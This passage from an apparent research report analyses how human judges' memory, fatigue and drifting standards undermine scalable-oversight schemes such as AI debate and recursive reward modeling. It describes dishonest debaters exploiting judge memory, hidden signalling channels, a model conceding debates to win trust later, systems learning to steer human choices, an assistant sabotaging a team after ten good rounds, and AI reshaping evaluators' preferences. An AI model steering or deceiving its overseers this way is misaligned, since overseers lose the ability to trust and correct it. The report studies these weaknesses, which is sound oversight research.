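The variance of personal bias was about twice that of the noise. Two guesses from the same person therefore have a correlation of about 2/3 around the population average, and the shared-state formula gives a ceiling of 1.5. This means that asking one person repeatedly tells you at most about as much as asking one and a half people once. Accounting for people's improvement with practice raises the ceiling to between 1.6 and 2.1. The ratio of bias to noise could be quite different for judging arguments, where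 a careful expert may have less personal bias than someone guessing the number of pearls in a glass.

Asking the same person again helps less when uᵢ is large, even if the judge is stateless, and memory makes repetition less useful still. The correlation between a person's first two guesses was above 0.8 when they submitted both at once and about 0.5 when several weeks passed between them. Averaging the two guesses reduced the squared error by 16 to 18 percent when they were submitted together and by about 30 percent when they were more than five weeks apart. However, people chose their own delays, and van Dolder and van den Assem note that a preregistered experiment by other researchers found no benefit from waiting.

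Averaging the guesses of a hundred different people doesn't remove all the error either, because they still share the same bias, μ. In 2015, the geometric mean of more than 400,000 guesses was 86 percent too high, and only about half of the individual guesses were less accurate. In the two previous years it was 19 and 32 percent too low.

### Inconsistency that leans one way

Annotators who contradict themselves at random do little harm to an average, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that the contradictions often aren't random. In both RLHF datasets they analyzed, they found many cases where one person gave very different scores to nearly identical material. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot conversations, one annotator scored the same reply to a greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

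The other dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains ratings by 100 people of the same 150 prompts, from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). Two pairs of prompts show when contradictions cancel out in the average. The prompts in each pair made the same request in different words. One pair was about finding security flaws in software, and the other was about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls. In each pair, 22 to 24 percent of annotators scored the two versions more than 30 points apart. The average scores for the two software prompts differed by only 1.1 points. For the reactor prompts they differed by 14.9 points, because many of the annotators changed their scores in the same direction.

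Ghafouri and colleagues then scored each PluriHarms annotator's inconsistency by comparing how much their ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they varied within random sets of their own ratings. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. They report that removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts.

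That headline figure may be too high. In the simulation with panels of five, labels flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 percent) when the panels came only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7 percent, so the headline figure may combine the two.

A high inconsistency score may also reflect careful judgment, because PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts ranging from mild to alarming. An annotator who calls everything about self-harm dangerous will look consistent, while one who separates a worried parent's question from a request for methods will look inconsistent and give lower scores on average. So the 13-point gap may partly reflect strictness, and filtering could remove some of the more discerning annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Their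 results show that treating annotators as interchangeable can hide a shift of several points, but not that earlier ratings caused it.

### Which kind of dependence people show

In most of the evidence, one case has only a small, brief effect on how people judge later, unrelated cases. The effects on umpires, asylum judges and translation raters are small enough that a developer who cares only about the average could offset them by collecting somewhat more data.

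Changes that last a session or longer are harder to average away. Recall tended to fall across the English screening experts, so a panel of experts who had all read 150 cases would share the decline. Adding more tired experts would give a more precise estimate of the late-session recall rate but wouldn't restore the early one. Shifts in standards can last even longer. The casino guesses also suggest that lasting differences between people can be larger than the noise in any one person's answers.

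Nobody seems to have published an estimate of ρ, the correlation between judges' errors, for people overseeing AI systems. Two judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.05 look independent to anyone comparing their records, yet that correlation is enough to limit a panel of any size to the precision of 20 independent judges.

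## Debate: where the proofs need fresh and independent judgments

The proofs about debate show that, under certain assumptions, an honest AI debater beats a dishonest one. They differ in how much they rely on the judge being stateless. In one protocol, the verifier has to measure, to within a fraction of a percentage point, how often people say yes to a single question. A judge who remembers her earlier answers ruins that measurement. In other protocols, the judge answers only one question per debate, so her memory matters only across debates.

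### A protocol for judges who waver

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the stochastic protocol in their 2023 paper for people who don't always give the same answer. The task is a written plan with T steps, such as the review of caffeine studies described earlier. Each step, whether mechanical or a human judgment, produces a 0 or a 1, and the last step's output is the plan's overall answer. Because human answers vary, the overall answer can too. One AI debater, Alice (A in the paper), claims that the plan would end in yes at least two thirds of the time. The other, Bob, disputes this. The theorem covers questions where the true probability of a yes is either above two thirds or below one third.

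The debaters work through the plan without asking anyone, because they can predict human answers from what they learned in training. At each step:

1. Alice states a probability p̂ that the result is 1, given the results so far. On a question of judgment, p̂ is a prediction of how often people would say yes.
2. Alice and Bob each get a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of the other. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. The sum is random as long as one of them plays fair, so neither can rig it.
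3. If the sum is at most p̂, the result of the step is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob can stop the debate by objecting to p̂.

If Bob never objects, the verifier accepts the last result. If Bob objects, the verifier collects r human answers to the disputed question and compares the share of yeses with p̂. Alice loses if the two differ by 1/(4d) or more, and wins otherwise. The values are

d = ⌈150K⌉ and r = 192d² log 100

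where the brackets mean rounding up, the logarithm is the natural one, and K depends on the plan.

If Alice's claim is true, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does (completeness). If the claim is false, an honest Bob limits Alice's chance of winning to at most 2/5 (soundness). Repeating the debate independently and taking the majority outcome makes the result more reliable. With 101 debates, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

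### Twenty million answers to one question

K measures how sensitive the plan is to changes in human judgment. If the chance of a yes changes by at most δ on every question, the chance that the plan ends in yes changes by less than Kδ. For a plan that picks one of a hundred questions at random and reports the answer, K is about 1. For a plan that asks an evenly balanced question 101 times and takes the majority, K is about 8, because a majority vote amplifies small changes in the chance of a yes. If a thousand near-certain checks must all succeed, K is close to 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the protocol saves human effort only when K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

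With K = 1, d is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600, or a sixth of a percentage point. So r is 192 × 150² × 4.605, which is about 19.9 million answers to one question. With K = 8, r is 1.3 billion. These numbers are "constant" only in the sense that they don't grow with the length of the plan.

These constants come from a proof, and nobody has tuned them for practical use. The paper's computer-checked version of the theorem uses different constants. The same proof works with d = 10 but gives a weaker guarantee. The paper's general bound on sampling error is also loose, and using the usual normal approximation instead cuts the number of answers needed by a factor of ten.

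| With K = 1 | d = 150, as in the paper | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| An honest Alice wins at least | 60% | 54% |
| A dishonest Alice wins at most | 40% | 49% |
| Tolerance | 0.17 points | 2.5 points |
| Answers per dispute, by the paper's formula | 19.9 million | 88,000 |
| Answers per dispute, by the normal approximation | 1.9 million | 8,700 |
| Debates needed for a 98% reliable verdict | About 100 | About 1,600 |

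In the last row, the looser version needs a cut-off at 52 percent of debates instead of 50 percent. The values for d = 10 and the normal approximation are not in the paper, but they follow from its proof.

### What happens when the judge remembers

The consequences below come from putting judges with memory into Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formulas, and don't appear in their paper.

Suppose people asked whether a study is flawed say yes three times out of four. Alice honestly states 3/4, and Bob objects. If the verifier asks one expert r times and she repeats her first verdict, the share of yeses will be 0 or 100 percent. Both are far from 75 percent, so Alice loses. Bob can win this way whenever the plan includes a question on which the judge is undecided, so completeness falls from 3/5 to zero.

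A dishonest Alice can benefit from the same memory. If people say yes 45 percent of the time, the plan that asks a question 101 times gets a yes majority in only about 16 percent of cases, so Alice's claim is false. She still states a probability of 1 at every step. Bob would object and almost certainly win if each answer were fresh, but if the judge repeats her first verdict, Alice wins whenever that verdict is yes. This happens 45 percent of the time, which is above the theorem's ceiling of 40 percent.

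Repeating the debate doesn't help if the same judge sees the same question each time. A similar problem affects a safety case sketch (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) that UK AISI published in 2025. It proposes that a developer accept an AI-written research paper only if the paper passes all of n debates. If a false paper has a 1 in 20 chance of passing each debate, its chance of passing three is 1 in 8,000 if the debates are independent, but still 1 in 20 if one lasting misjudgment decides all three.

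Asking many different people avoids the repetition, but those people still share states that affect their judgments. In the previous section, a shared correlation of 0.05 left a typical error of 11 percentage points however many judgments the developer collected. With a tolerance of a sixth of a percentage point, an honest Alice would lose about 99 percent of disputes over evenly balanced questions. For her to win 98 percent of them, the correlation would have to be below about two in a million. In the version with d = 10, the limit is about one in 2,000.

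Alice also has no single probability to predict if a judge's answers vary with memory, fatigue or question order. In the first annotation experiment on question order, swapping two questions changed the hate speech rate by 7.3 points, which is 44 times the tolerance for K = 1. Even the half-point effect among asylum judges is three times the tolerance. These effects do no harm if each rater has just judged something different, because they then average into one stable figure. They matter when many raters arrive in the same state, or when Alice learned to predict rested raters and the verifier asks tired ones.

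### Small shifts are survivable

The definition of K limits the damage from a small change in people's answers. If tiredness moves the probability of each answer by at most 3 percentage points and K is 1, the plan's chance of ending in yes moves by less than 3 percentage points. A claim that was true by a comfortable margin stays true. An honest Alice can still lose a dispute, but only because the verifier's tolerance is so narrow.

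The developer can widen the tolerance by δ, the largest expected shift, so that an honest Alice survives Bob's objections. But a dishonest Alice can then misstate each probability by roughly 2δ, one δ from the wider tolerance and another from a shift in her favor. This can move the plan's outcome by up to 2Kδ. A dishonest Alice's ceiling can rise from 40 to 50 percent before majority voting stops working, so widening the tolerance works only if Kδ is below 5 points. The protocol could therefore tolerate shifts of up to 5 points with K = 1, but only about 0.6 points with K = 8.

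Even if the shift varies, the sample average will still be accurate to within about δ as long as the judge's chance of saying yes stays within δ of its usual value after any history. Many of the order effects between unrelated cases would satisfy this condition for a δ of a few percentage points. An undecided judge who remembers her own verdict violates it, because her chance of saying yes jumps to 0 or 100 percent after her first answer.

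### Writing the history into the query

Redefining the query to include everything the judge has seen and said so far makes any judge formally stateless. Two occasions with different histories are then different queries, so the judge's answer depends only on the query, as the theorem requires.

The redefinition makes queries much longer. If an expert has answered 200 questions, each with a thousand words of material, her next query is more than 200,000 words long. The debaters have to predict how that whole history affects her answer, and the verifier's work grows with the length of the query.

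She also can't answer the same query twice, because her first answer becomes part of the history. To collect r answers, the verifier would need r people who had all given the same answers to the same 200 questions. Even 8,700 answers per dispute would require at least 1.7 million preparatory judgments. If only the previous item affected her answer, the query would need to include only that item, but beliefs and standards can last much longer.

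The redefinition also changes what Alice has to prove, because she now has to predict what the judge will say after a particular history. If the debaters chose the material in that history, they helped determine which answer counts as correct. Alice's prediction could then be accurate even though the judge has been misled.

### Resetting the debaters

The protocol already relies on forgetting, but only by the AI systems. In cross-examination, a technique that Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit to Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, a participant can question a copy of a debater that hasn't seen the rest of the debate. A debater who is making up a story can normally adjust each statement to fit the last, but the copy doesn't know what the debater has said since, so a lie is more likely to produce a contradiction.

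In theory, debate between players of unlimited ability can settle the problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Cross-examination extends this to the problems in NEXP, which include some whose solutions take exponentially long to check.

Resetting a model restores the same debater, but nobody can reset a human judge. Replacing her with a newcomer removes what she remembered, but it also replaces her knowledge and standards, so the new judge is a different function H. If only 20 people understand the subject, collecting 8,700 answers to one question means asking each of them 435 times.

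A developer could instead train a model to imitate human judges and reset it between judgments. UK AISI's safety case takes this approach, with a simulated judge that might represent the average of several people or a sample of them. Although the simulation would be stateless, its training data would come from people who are not. The safety case therefore requires limits on the systematic error of both the people and the simulation.

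It sets random errors aside because they "should wash out over the course of training". This is true of independent errors, but errors shared by a whole session average out only if training covers many sessions, and a lasting change in the judges' standards doesn't average out.

### Judges who are wrong about some questions

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post by Geoffrey Irving for UK AISI, deals with systematic errors. Irving assumes that a stateless judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, though nobody knows which questions these are.

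His remedy is to let Bob overrule the judge. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ as ones the judge gets wrong. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument holds up no matter which of the judge's answers, up to that fraction, are wrong.

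A list of every marked question would be impossibly long. Irving suggests taking a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. The verifier resets Cliff every time so that earlier questions can't influence the answer. It also tests Cliff on a sample from μ to check that Cliff doesn't mark too many questions.

The choice of μ is a problem even if the judge is stateless. People may be wrong about very few of the questions they usually meet, but trained debaters could steer towards unusual questions that people get wrong most of the time. Measuring errors on the questions that debates produce would avoid this problem, but the developer would still have to assume that people make few errors on those questions.

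A reader of the post objected that the questions relevant to any one topic are a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob might be allowed to mark every one of them, leaving Alice with nothing to argue from. Measuring ε is also hard when nobody knows the right answers. Irving suggests comparing ordinary judgments with those of larger and more expert teams. Failing that, a developer could raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it slightly.

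The judge's changing state creates a further problem, which Irving doesn't discuss. Suppose she has ten states and is wrong about a different 2 percent of questions in each. She might overlook statistical flaws when tired, for instance, and trust confident claims after a run of good reports. Cliff's rule doesn't depend on her state, so it must cover all ten sets of errors. If they don't overlap, ε has to be 20 percent, and Alice needs an argument that survives errors on a fifth of all questions. Letting the rule depend on the judge's state would bring ε back to 2 percent, but the protocol provides no way to observe that state.

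Debaters who can influence the judge's state would make this worse. If her errors are fixed, a dishonest debater has to find an argument that depends on a question she gets wrong, but if they vary with her state, the debater could choose the question it needs and then try to put her in a state where she gets it wrong.

### Can debaters steer the judge?

Holland and colleagues point out that the rules of debate let debaters choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order, even when every statement has to be accurate. The researchers prove that a debater can pass on extra information while still winning, but they don't prove that these choices can change the judge's later verdicts.

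In one example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice wins honestly but selects evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which the judge was never asked about. In the mathematical version, Alice shifts every stated probability by a small amount Δ, up or down depending on the hidden message. If Δ is below 1/(16d), Alice's chance of winning hardly changes. The information conveyed grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until the message is clear.

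With K = 1, the largest such Δ is 1/2,400, or 0.04 percentage points, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. The hidden channel is therefore slow in this protocol, though debaters who choose words and evidence have more scope to use such a channel than debaters who adjust a probability.

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob object to a persistent lean over the last N steps, even when no single step is far enough off to justify an objection. The threshold for the average deviation is 1/(4d√N), which is less than 0.02 percentage points when K = 1 and N = 100. The check works against the strategy they study, but it would also penalize an honest Alice if the human raters had all drifted in one direction by more than that threshold. It therefore requires judges who are even more stable than the original protocol needs.

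Experiments on simpler tasks show that a computer can learn to steer people's choices by exploiting the effects of their earlier experience. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to predict people's choices from what they had seen and done so far. They then trained a second system to manipulate the first, and tested the second system on people recruited online.

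In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, which sometimes hid rewards. The system had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. It tended to put rewards behind the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and behind the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one. The 157 participants chose the target 70 percent of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards.

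In another task, people had to press a key for common shapes and hold back for rare ones, which made up a tenth of the 350 trials. The system could change only the order of the shapes, and it didn't see how the person was responding. People made 9.5 errors on average when the order was random and 11.7 when the system chose it. The system put more of the rare shapes towards the end, where people in the original data had been more likely to make mistakes.

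In the last task, people could invest money with the system, which decided how much to return. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained it to maximize its own earnings, it returned a lot at first and then sharply less once people trusted it. *Learning to Lie* (2025) reports a similar result for teams. An AI assistant behaved well for ten rounds and then lowered the team's scores.

These tasks differ greatly from judging arguments. In the reward task, the system controlled what people gained from each choice, which debaters normally don't. Steering people also depended on having a good model of them. A system trained against a standard learning algorithm got the target chosen only 58 percent of the time when the researchers ran it against their model of human players. But a developer who trains debaters on thousands of human verdicts gives them the data to build a better model. The order experiment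 is the closest to debate, and in it, presenting the same material in a different order produced 23 percent more errors.

Whether training would reward steering the judge from one debate to the next depends on how the developer assigns credit. If the developer rewards each debate separately, a debater gains nothing in training from putting the judge in a useful state for the next one. When copies of one model argue both sides, a judge who becomes more lenient helps one copy and hurts the other. Both are good reasons to expect less steering.

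They apply less well when the judge answers several questions within one debate, because an early answer can help a debater win that debate. They also don't apply to a model that has acquired some aim of its own. Such a model might lose one debate on purpose if conceding makes the judge trust it in a more important one. A proof that honesty is the best strategy in each debate doesn't cover this case, because a judge who remembers earlier debates turns the series into a single long game.

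### Catching a lie once in 64 runs

The October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues needs only one human answer per run, but many runs. Alice breaks a claim into smaller claims and says which are true. Bob picks one at random, which Alice breaks down in turn. After a fixed number of levels, a human judge checks the last claim. If the original claim was false, Alice must have lied about some of the smaller ones, and Bob succeeds if his picks land on a lie at every level.

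Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice lied about at least 17. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he finds a lie with probability at least 17/66, or slightly more than 1/4. If Alice had said that only 50 papers support the claim, she could have made it look true with a single lie, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as 1/50.

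Li and colleagues measure this with a number ρ, called fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each smaller claim a weight, so that any set of lies big enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. If Bob then picks a claim with probability proportional to its weight, the chance of finding a lie is at least 1/ρ. ρ is about 4 in the example with two thirds of the papers, and 50 in the example with 50 papers. The protocol sets a limit on ρ, and Alice loses immediately if her argument exceeds it.

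With ρ = 4 and three levels, a lie reaches the judge with probability at least (1/4)³, or 1/64. After n independent runs, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − (63/64)ⁿ, which first reaches 99 percent at n = 293. Those 293 runs are far fewer than the 970,299 final claims in a full 99 × 99 × 99 tree. But in the worst case the judge would see about 288 sound claims and only five false ones, even though Alice lied about the main claim. If Alice is usually honest, false claims will be rarer still, and people searching for rare targets may miss more of them.

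Li and colleagues assume that the judge is always right about the last claim, so their theorem doesn't cover misses or false alarms. If the judge independently overlooks 30 percent of false claims, raising the number of runs from 293 to 419 makes up for it. But if there is a 10 percent chance that she is in a state where she accepts everything, and the state lasts for all the runs, no number of runs will catch the lie more than 90 percent of the time, because her misses are no longer independent.

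False alarms do more damage. If the judge wrongly objects to 1 percent of sound claims and one objection is enough for Alice to lose, an honest Alice has a 95 percent chance of losing at least once in 293 runs. The developer could instead count objections, which an honest Alice would draw in 1 percent of runs and a dishonest one in about 2.5 percent. Telling the two apart with 99 percent reliability takes about 1,500 runs, if the judge's false alarm rate never changes.

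That is a lot to ask of a person, because honesty and lying differ by only about 1.5 percentage points in this example. Over 200 cases, the English screening experts' recall rate fell by 1.4 points, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. A similar drift in an overseer could hide nearly all the evidence of a lie. It could also make honesty look like lying, if the developer measured her false alarm rate late in one session and then used her answers from the start of the next.

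Li and colleagues' limit on black-box protocols rules out a design that needs far fewer queries. The number of queries must grow in proportion to ρ to the power of the number of levels, which means at least 63 queries for 99 percent reliability in this example. The bound counts Bob's predictions of human judgment as well as the judge's real answers, so the debaters can handle most of the queries. The judge may need to give only one answer if the debaters examine the whole tree, but the tree soon becomes too large even for them.

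### One judgment per debate

Some protocols hardly use the judge, which is the best reply to worries about memory. In the 2023 paper's protocol for judges who always give the same answer, Alice writes out every step of the plan, Bob points to one that is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. The February 2026 paper on debate query complexity applies the idea to circuits of logic gates. The verifier reads roughly 23 bits for a circuit of a million gates. Twenty of them give the location of the disputed gate, and the other three are Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a similar reduction in what the verifier reads is possible for every problem that debate can efficiently decide.

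A judge who answers only one question per debate has no earlier answers in that debate to contradict or copy. Small shifts in her judgment also do limited harm. If tiredness changes her answer on 3 percent of questions, about 3 percent of verdicts change. In the stochastic protocol, a 3-point shift in every rater would make an honest Alice lose nearly every dispute that goes to a count. A developer who needs so few answers could also afford to hire a new judge for each debate.

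However, the result doesn't show that 23 bits of human judgment are enough. The verifier in the proof is a deterministic machine that checks a logic gate, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem how much work questions about human values would add. If the disputed step is whether a study has a serious flaw, 20 bits may be enough to locate that step, but the judge still has to read the study. And if people waver over the answer, one response isn't enough to tell whether the true probability is 0.5 or 0.75.

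Training also involves many debates. If the same expert decides 200 of them in a week, her state may change with each one. If she makes a mistake, that debate has no other answers to offset it.

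## Recursive reward modeling: what happens when the evaluator changes between levels

If an expert misjudges a debate, the developer learns something false from that debate. In recursive reward modeling, an expert's mistake can also distort her later judgments, because her verdicts train the AI assistants that will help her evaluate harder tasks. A change in her judgment at one level can therefore affect every level above it.

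### The procedure and the argument for it

Leike and colleagues start with tasks that a person can judge alone:

1. The user trains a first agent, A₁, by plain reward modeling.
2. A₁ helps her judge a second agent, A₂, whose outputs she couldn't judge unaided. It might summarize data for her or solve smaller problems that she hands over.
3. Her assisted feedback trains A₂ in the same way, and A₂ then helps her judge A₃.

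To train an agent that writes research papers, for example, a developer might first train an assistant that checks whether the experiments were done correctly and whether the paper reports them accurately.

Leike and colleagues assume that a reward model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it. They suggest that if errors also stay within bounds from level to level, one could argue by induction that every agent does what the user intends, because she can train A₁ properly and can use any sound assistant to train a sound successor. They call the accumulation of errors an open question and say that success is not guaranteed. Unlike debate, the method has no theorem that a judge's memory could invalidate. But changes in the user's state threaten the inductive step, which has to work as well at level five as at level two.

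The procedure depends on a constant evaluator in four places.

| Step | What has to stay constant |
|---|---|
| The user gives feedback on A₁ | Her standard, from the first verdict to the last |
| The reward model scores A₁'s outputs during training | Her opinion of such outputs since she gave the feedback |
| She judges A₂ with A₁'s help | Her standard, although A₁ now influences what she reads |
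| A₂ helps her judge A₃ | How carefully she checks an assistant's work |

### What a reward model learns from a changing judge

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each output a score and derives the chance of preferring one output to another from the gap between their scores:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

A gap of 0 means an even chance, and a gap of 1 means a 73 percent chance of preferring the first.

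Suppose a judge compares a careful report with a smoother but shallower one. When she is fresh, the gap is +1 in favor of the careful report. When she is tired, the gap is −0.5, so she prefers the careful report only 38 percent of the time. If 70 percent of her labels come from fresh sessions and 30 percent from tired ones, she prefers the careful report 62.5 percent of the time. The reward model learns the corresponding gap, which is about +0.5, half the gap when she is fresh. Once tired labels exceed about 65 percent, training favors the shallower report.

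A strong preference shrinks even more. Suppose a fresh judge prefers a sound report to a dangerously flawed one 98 percent of the time, a gap of 4, but misses the flaw when tired and chooses at random. With the same 70/30 mixture, the learned gap is 1.6, although the weighted average of the two gaps is 2.8. At the ideal end point of training described earlier, with a penalty λ of 1, a gap of 4 multiplies the odds of the sound report by 55, while a gap of 1.6 multiplies them by about 5.

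The share of labels from tired sessions may also vary by topic. If the judge leaves long reports for the afternoon, 70 percent of the labels on long reports might come from tired sessions, even if only 30 percent of all labels do. In the first example, the reward model would then favor careful work in short reports and, very slightly, shallow work in long ones. It receives the two outputs and the verdict but no information about the judge's state, so it can't separate the effect of her fatigue from the effect of report length.

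### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the general form of this mixture, in which the reward model fits the average of the preferences in each state. They hypothesize that stressed raters favor comforting answers, and they offer a plan for testing this but no data from raters. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate content or label harmful material, and it is unclear whether such strain affects how people compare chatbot responses.

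If the hypothesis is right, raters should increasingly favor comforting responses as they see more distressing material. Testing this would require developers' private records, but outsiders could check whether models are unusually comforting in response to prompts about trauma and loneliness but not to neutral questions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit with 200 prompts and at least five responses to each. It would measure features such as how soon a response validates the user's feelings and how much practical advice it offers. They would first try these measures on three training stages of one openly available model. A positive result would show that the measures detect a difference in style, but not that rater strain caused it, since a company might have made its model comforting on purpose.

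They also point out a weakness in how developers check reward models. The usual test compares a reward model's predictions with human labels it wasn't trained on. If those labels come from the same strained raters, a reward model that has learned their bias will pass.

### How errors grow from level to level

Whether errors accumulate depends on how much of one level's error reaches the next. Suppose each level adds b percentage points of new error and passes on a multiple a of the error it inherits:

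errorₖ = a × errorₖ₋₁ + b

With b = 1 and a = 0.5, the error never exceeds 2 points, however many levels there are. With a = 1, it reaches 10 points at level ten, and with a = 1.2 it reaches 26. The multiple a can exceed 1 if an assistant's small mistake leads the user into a larger one. An argument by induction needs a limit on a that holds at every level, and a judge's state could raise this multiple in three ways.

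In recursive reward modeling, the same person judges at every level. Leike and colleagues compare the method to a company in which managers evaluate their staff and are themselves evaluated on their team's results. The user teaches the employees, teaches the managers how to evaluate them and instructs the chief executive. In a real company, different people would do these jobs, and one might notice what another had missed. If a single user is too lenient about statistics during the month in which she trains a statistics checker, the checker will learn her leniency. She may return to her usual standard the next month, but the checker will still apply the lenient one when it helps her judge research papers.

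Hiring more evaluators helps less if they share a bias. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss a plan with the same step-by-step structure as recursive reward modeling, in which each generation of AI agents produces the evidence that the next generation is safe. They warn that training on human approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch, and that biases shared across reviewers make these errors correlated. For instance, ten papers might each support the conclusion that a new model is safe while relying on the same mistaken assumption about how models behave. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight methods have no good way to combine such dependent findings, and that these methods rely on the assumption that a single person can judge each subtask correctly.

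Trust can also raise a, because the user leaves more to assistants whose remaining mistakes she can't see. In the example above, suppose a starts at 0.5 for the step from level one to level two and rises by 0.1 with each further level because she checks less. At level four, the error is 2.3 points, compared with 1.9 if a stays at 0.5, and few developers would detect the difference. At level ten, it is almost 12 points, compared with 2.

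Finally, the assistant can change the evaluator's standards. Leike and colleagues note that the list of things to check has to be complete, because training can push an agent in any direction on whatever the list omits. They suggest having one agent propose the list and another criticize its omissions. But a person who has judged a hundred papers from summaries of their results and methods may come to think of a good paper as one that summarizes well. This form of criteria drift would make her less likely to notice omissions from the list.

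### When an AI system can change what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) formally models this kind of influence. Each person has a cognitive state θ, which corresponds to the judge's state s in this report and covers everything that affects how they evaluate outcomes, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI system's actions change both the outside world and θ, and the same event can earn a different reward under a different θ. A developer therefore has to decide which version of the person should evaluate outcomes.

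In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes the first exposure, which subtracts 100 points of reward, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure adds 100 points. If the system maximizes the total reward Bob gives at the time, converting him produces a net gain from the third step onward.

The developer could try to protect Bob by continuing to use his original preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest that reward modeling can be interpreted this way, since the developer first learns what a person wants and then trains the agent to provide it. But if Bob already believes the theories when the developer records his preferences, the agent will work to keep him believing them, even if he starts to doubt them. Retraining may not help, because if the agent has preserved Bob's views, he can express the same preference again.

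This interpretation fits a reward model that stays fixed after the initial feedback. Leike and colleagues recommend collecting feedback while the agent trains, which lets a person's later views count but also lets the agent influence the judgments that determine its reward. For chatbots, Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to an objective in which the person evaluates everything afterwards, in whatever state the system has left them. Training on the second objective could reward flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information. An assistant in recursive reward modeling could face the same incentive, because the user rates its help after reading what it wrote and might rate reassurance more highly than an awkward doubt.

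Limiting how far ahead the agent plans removes some of these incentives, since an agent that considers only the next step gains nothing from influence that brings reward later. It can still choose clickbait, which brings reward immediately but loses the user's trust later. Leike and colleagues mention another safeguard, in which the agent plans ahead but scores every future outcome with its current reward function. Such an agent has no reason to change the function, but it may still change the person. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. An AI system that follows this wish helps him become a poet, and he then finds that he hates the life.

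These examples show that an incentive to influence people can exist, but they don't measure its strength in real training. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose evaluation counts. Each either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that the AI system often could do nothing. One of the cautious rules permits a plan only if every possible version of the person would prefer it to inaction.

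They also note that adding θ to the model's description of the world doesn't settle which version of the evaluator should count. The answer seems easy for a tired judge, because she would probably endorse her rested verdicts. It is harder when a year of working with an assistant has changed an expert's standards. She may have learned something, or she may have adapted to what the assistant is good at, and her old and new selves could disagree about which happened.

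### A fresh copy for every question

Iterated amplification, the broader method that includes recursive reward modeling, comes closer to a stateless judge. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe a person, H, who splits a hard question into subquestions, has copies of a model, X, answer them, and combines the answers. X is then trained to give the combined answer directly. At first X answers at random, so H does all the work. As X improves, H can build on its answers to tackle harder questions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person also uses the model's help to inspect it whenever it changes.

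If training goes well, X approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person. If each copy asks five subquestions and this continues for eight levels, the bottom level contains 390,625 questions. An independent copy of X answers each subquestion, so in the idealized picture no copy gets tired or remembers the previous question.

The real person still has to supply examples. To save her time, Christiano and colleagues train a second model, H′, to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers. The input to H′ is the question and the subquestions and answers so far. This includes what she has just read on the same question, but not the other questions she answered that day. The researchers keep retraining H′ because the answers she receives change as X improves, but her own standards may change too.

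In their experiments, a hand-written algorithm replaced the person, and the tasks were puzzles such as finding the distance between two points in a network. Learning to split these puzzles took tens of thousands of examples, and Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more. A person who spent five minutes on each of 20,000 examples would need about 1,700 hours, close to a year of full-time work. The experiments show that the training method can work, but not how a person would change over that year.

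Imitating her would also change how her errors are distributed. Suppose she handles a step correctly 95 percent of the time when fresh and 60 percent when tired, and is tired in 30 percent of sessions. If H′ samples from this mixture anew for each step, it will get 84.5 percent of steps right, and its errors will be independent, which makes them easier to correct by majority vote. But if an answer requires ten correct steps in a row, H′ succeeds only 19 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the real person, who stays in one state throughout. She does better because her errors are concentrated in her tired sessions, which nearly always fail, while more than half of her fresh sessions succeed.

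### What judges lose without context

Iterated amplification depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, which *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) summarizes as the claim that people can divide tasks into small, mostly independent subtasks. The research organization Ought (2020) tested a version of this hypothesis with people who each saw only a small part of an argument.

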